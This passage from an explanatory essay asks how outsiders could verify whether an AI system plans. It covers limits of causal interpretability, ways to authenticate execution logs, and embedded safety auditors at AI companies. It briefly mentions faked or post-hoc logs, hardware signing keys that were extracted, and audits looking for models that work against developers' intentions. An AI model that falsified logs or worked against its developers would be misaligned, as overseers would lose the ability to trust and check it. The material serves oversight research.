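Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or, the operation behind the winning rule at Nim. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, which should be 1 if exactly one input is 1. Several algorithms can compute this from simpler steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

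Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they removed parts of the network and kept every remaining circuit that still gave the right answers. They then listed the ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched their steps under interchange interventions. These are the results for one network:

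| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Total interpretations of circuits | 45,543 |
| Perfect alignments with the two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so even a score of 100 per cent could not show which of them the network used.

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but couldn't check the earlier layers.

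These counts overstate the difficulty for someone who only wants to know whether a network searches. Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, and its location doesn't matter for this question. It would be enough if every explanation that fitted well included a comparison of possible futures. But some explanations in the experiment involved different algorithms, so those that fit well may not all include one.

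Exclusive-or is also an unusually weak test. Its four input combinations give at most 16 pairs of base and source. A chess network offers vastly more pairs, and each is another chance for a wrong algorithm to fail. In support of this, Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations fell when they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. But a chess network is also larger, so it has more parts that an explanation could be matched to, and nobody knows whether the variety of chess positions would outweigh this.

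### When the mapping does the computing

A more general objection concerns the rules for matching an algorithm to a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if researchers may transform the activations in any reversible way before matching them. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

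1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

The second and third conditions help explain how this is possible. Imagine a chess network that chooses moves by recognising patterns and never looks ahead. Its activations still identify the position, so a sufficiently complicated transformation could read the position from them, calculate what a tree search would have found, and set the activations so that the network played the corresponding move. The network would pass every test for tree search even though only the transformation had done any searching.

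The theorem shows that such a transformation exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn transformations from examples. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose a name.

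In experiments on models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a complicated transformation let the algorithm match models of every size perfectly even before training, when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the match was nearly perfect from the start.

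Learning a transformation did not always work. In another task, a small network had to compare pairs of inputs, and one of the three proposed algorithms began by copying the first input. That algorithm's score stayed around 50 per cent, even with a complicated transformation. Sutter and colleagues think the transformation wasn't powerful enough.

### Answers to these objections

One response is to restrict the transformation to rotations, which are too simple to do much computing themselves. Rotations gave more sensible results in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The match in the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect only after full training, and it rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy at the task. However, the restriction is justified only if networks store information in this simple way, and there is good evidence that they don't always. The restriction also doesn't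 guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of neurons without rotating anything and still found many alignments.

Another response is to test the alignment on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues learned a transformation from sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low. This suggests the transformation had memorised facts about particular names. The new cases have to differ enough from the old ones, though, because the same kind of transformation did well on unseen sentences when the names were familiar. For a chess network, researchers could learn the alignment from middlegames and test it on endgames, or go from positions with two promising moves to positions with four.

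Researchers can also combine several kinds of evidence. The case for planning in the Sokoban network is persuasive partly because probes, interventions, the weights and the network's use of extra time all support the same mechanism. A wrong explanation might pass one of these tests by accident but is much less likely to pass them all. Méloux and colleagues recommend this approach and doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since two very different circuits may differ in size by only one neuron.

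Some researchers accept that there may be no single correct explanation and ask only whether an explanation is useful. If an alignment lets someone predict a network's moves and change them at will, it may not matter that another alignment would too. This is reasonable if the goal is to control a system, but less satisfactory if the goal is to learn whether it plans, because an explanation that includes a search might be no more useful than one that doesn't.

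A developer who controls training can also train a network until interchange interventions on chosen parts have the effects that an algorithm predicts, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes. Researchers could use such networks to check whether their methods find a search that they know is there. This doesn't help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

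These objections are less damaging than the problem of judging from behaviour alone. No number of moves can distinguish the three Nim programs, but anyone who looks inside can easily tell a table of 216 entries from a search. For trained networks, access to internals rules out many explanations that behaviour leaves open, though more than one may remain.

### Checking that a log is genuine

An outsider who receives an execution log also needs to know that it came from the system customers use. The provider might have logged a different version or produced the log afterwards. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one ARC Prize had tested.

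As a simple safeguard, the provider can publish a cryptographic hash of the program, the weights and each log. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost always changes the code, so the provider can't alter a log later without being caught. But the log could already have been false when it was hashed.

An auditor with access to the weights can check whether the logs are genuine by replaying some of the logged runs with the same inputs and random numbers. If the provider has faked 5 per cent of its logs, an auditor who replays 60 picked at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, because 0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.05. This takes only as much computing as the 60 original runs. Small rounding differences between chips can complicate the comparison, so the auditor has to decide in advance how large a difference to accept.

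A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to show anyone the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and attaches a proof to each output. Anyone can use the proof to check that the committed network produced that output from that input. These proofs are slow to generate. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in just under 15 minutes, while the run itself takes seconds at most. Newer systems may be faster, but the leading commercial models are also much larger. To establish that a product uses tree search, the proof would have to cover the search program and every call it makes to the network.

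Trusted hardware takes far less computation. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded, then uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a statement that this software produced the output. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that running Nvidia's H100 chips in this mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. The outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip, which is in the provider's building. In 2025 researchers with physical access to some servers of this type extracted the servers' signing keys.

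A valid proof or signature can show that a certain program ran, but someone independent still has to read the code to find out whether that program searches.

### Auditors inside the companies

The simplest way to find out whether a system plans is to have someone examine its internals. Until 2026, independent evaluators mostly tested AI models from outside the companies that built them, often shortly before release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

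Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, an evaluation organisation. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems.

News reports differ on whether the evaluator METR can see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says the architecture is off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic may remove some details of it from METR's published reports. If METR can't see the architecture, it may be unable to study how a network computes its answers. If Anthropic only restricts publication, METR could find out whether a network searches but might not be allowed to explain how it knows.

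An earlier project shows how much readers may then have to take on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own research.

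OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) quotes the company's statement that assessors will receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and other internal material, depending on what each assessment needs. An assessor with the relevant source code could quickly establish whether a product calls its model once or runs a tree search around it. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting networks, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, so it will have the kind of access needed to look for learned search.

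However, none of the four assignments is to find out whether a product plans. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

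The access is also narrower than an employee's. Apollo will receive code and training results and can query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information to protect its intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

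Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* explains that AI companies' trade secrets can overlap with the evidence evaluators need. A new search method would be a valuable secret, so companies have a reason to protect the information that would settle whether their products search. A company might therefore let an auditor confirm that its product runs a search without publishing the code or logs. Readers who trusted the auditor would have good evidence, but they couldn't check it themselves.

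An auditor's answer also applies only to the version examined. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint can miss problems that arise earlier in development. Planning can also change between versions. The Sokoban network began to form plans only during training, and a later update could add or remove a search in either the network or the program around it.

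### Claims and the access they need

The table gives the weakest access that would provide good evidence for each claim. Where that access is to source code or a log, the auditor also needs evidence that the code or log belongs to the deployed system.

| Claim | Weakest access that supports it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system's choices encode a world model | Outputs, plus independent evidence that the system is competent at many goals with several steps | Whether it uses the model to choose |
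| The system can answer counterfactual questions | Outputs on new problems of many kinds, with hidden conditions to infer | Whether it simulates the alternative or uses a shortcut |
| The product runs several chains of reasoning | Accurate token counts that are too high for one chain | Whether the product summarised its work and continued, and whether several chains would form a tree |
| The product contains a tree search | Source code | Whether the search ran on a given occasion |
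| A tree search chose this answer | Source code and a full execution log | What the network computed during each call |
| The product runs no search program | All the source code that handles a request | Whether the network has learned to search |
| The network has information about its later moves | Activations and a probe | Whether the information affects its choice |
| The network looks ahead | Interventions on the future moves it represents | Whether it simulates those moves or recognises a pattern |
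| The network compares several futures | Interventions on the value of each branch, including on new kinds of cases | Whether another algorithm predicts the same effects |
| The system rejected a move because it predicted a loss | An intervention that changes only the prediction | Whether the intervention changed something else as well |
| The network does not search internally | Weights, and an explanation of the mechanism that holds up on new kinds of cases | Whether it searches on untested inputs or in an unfamiliar way |
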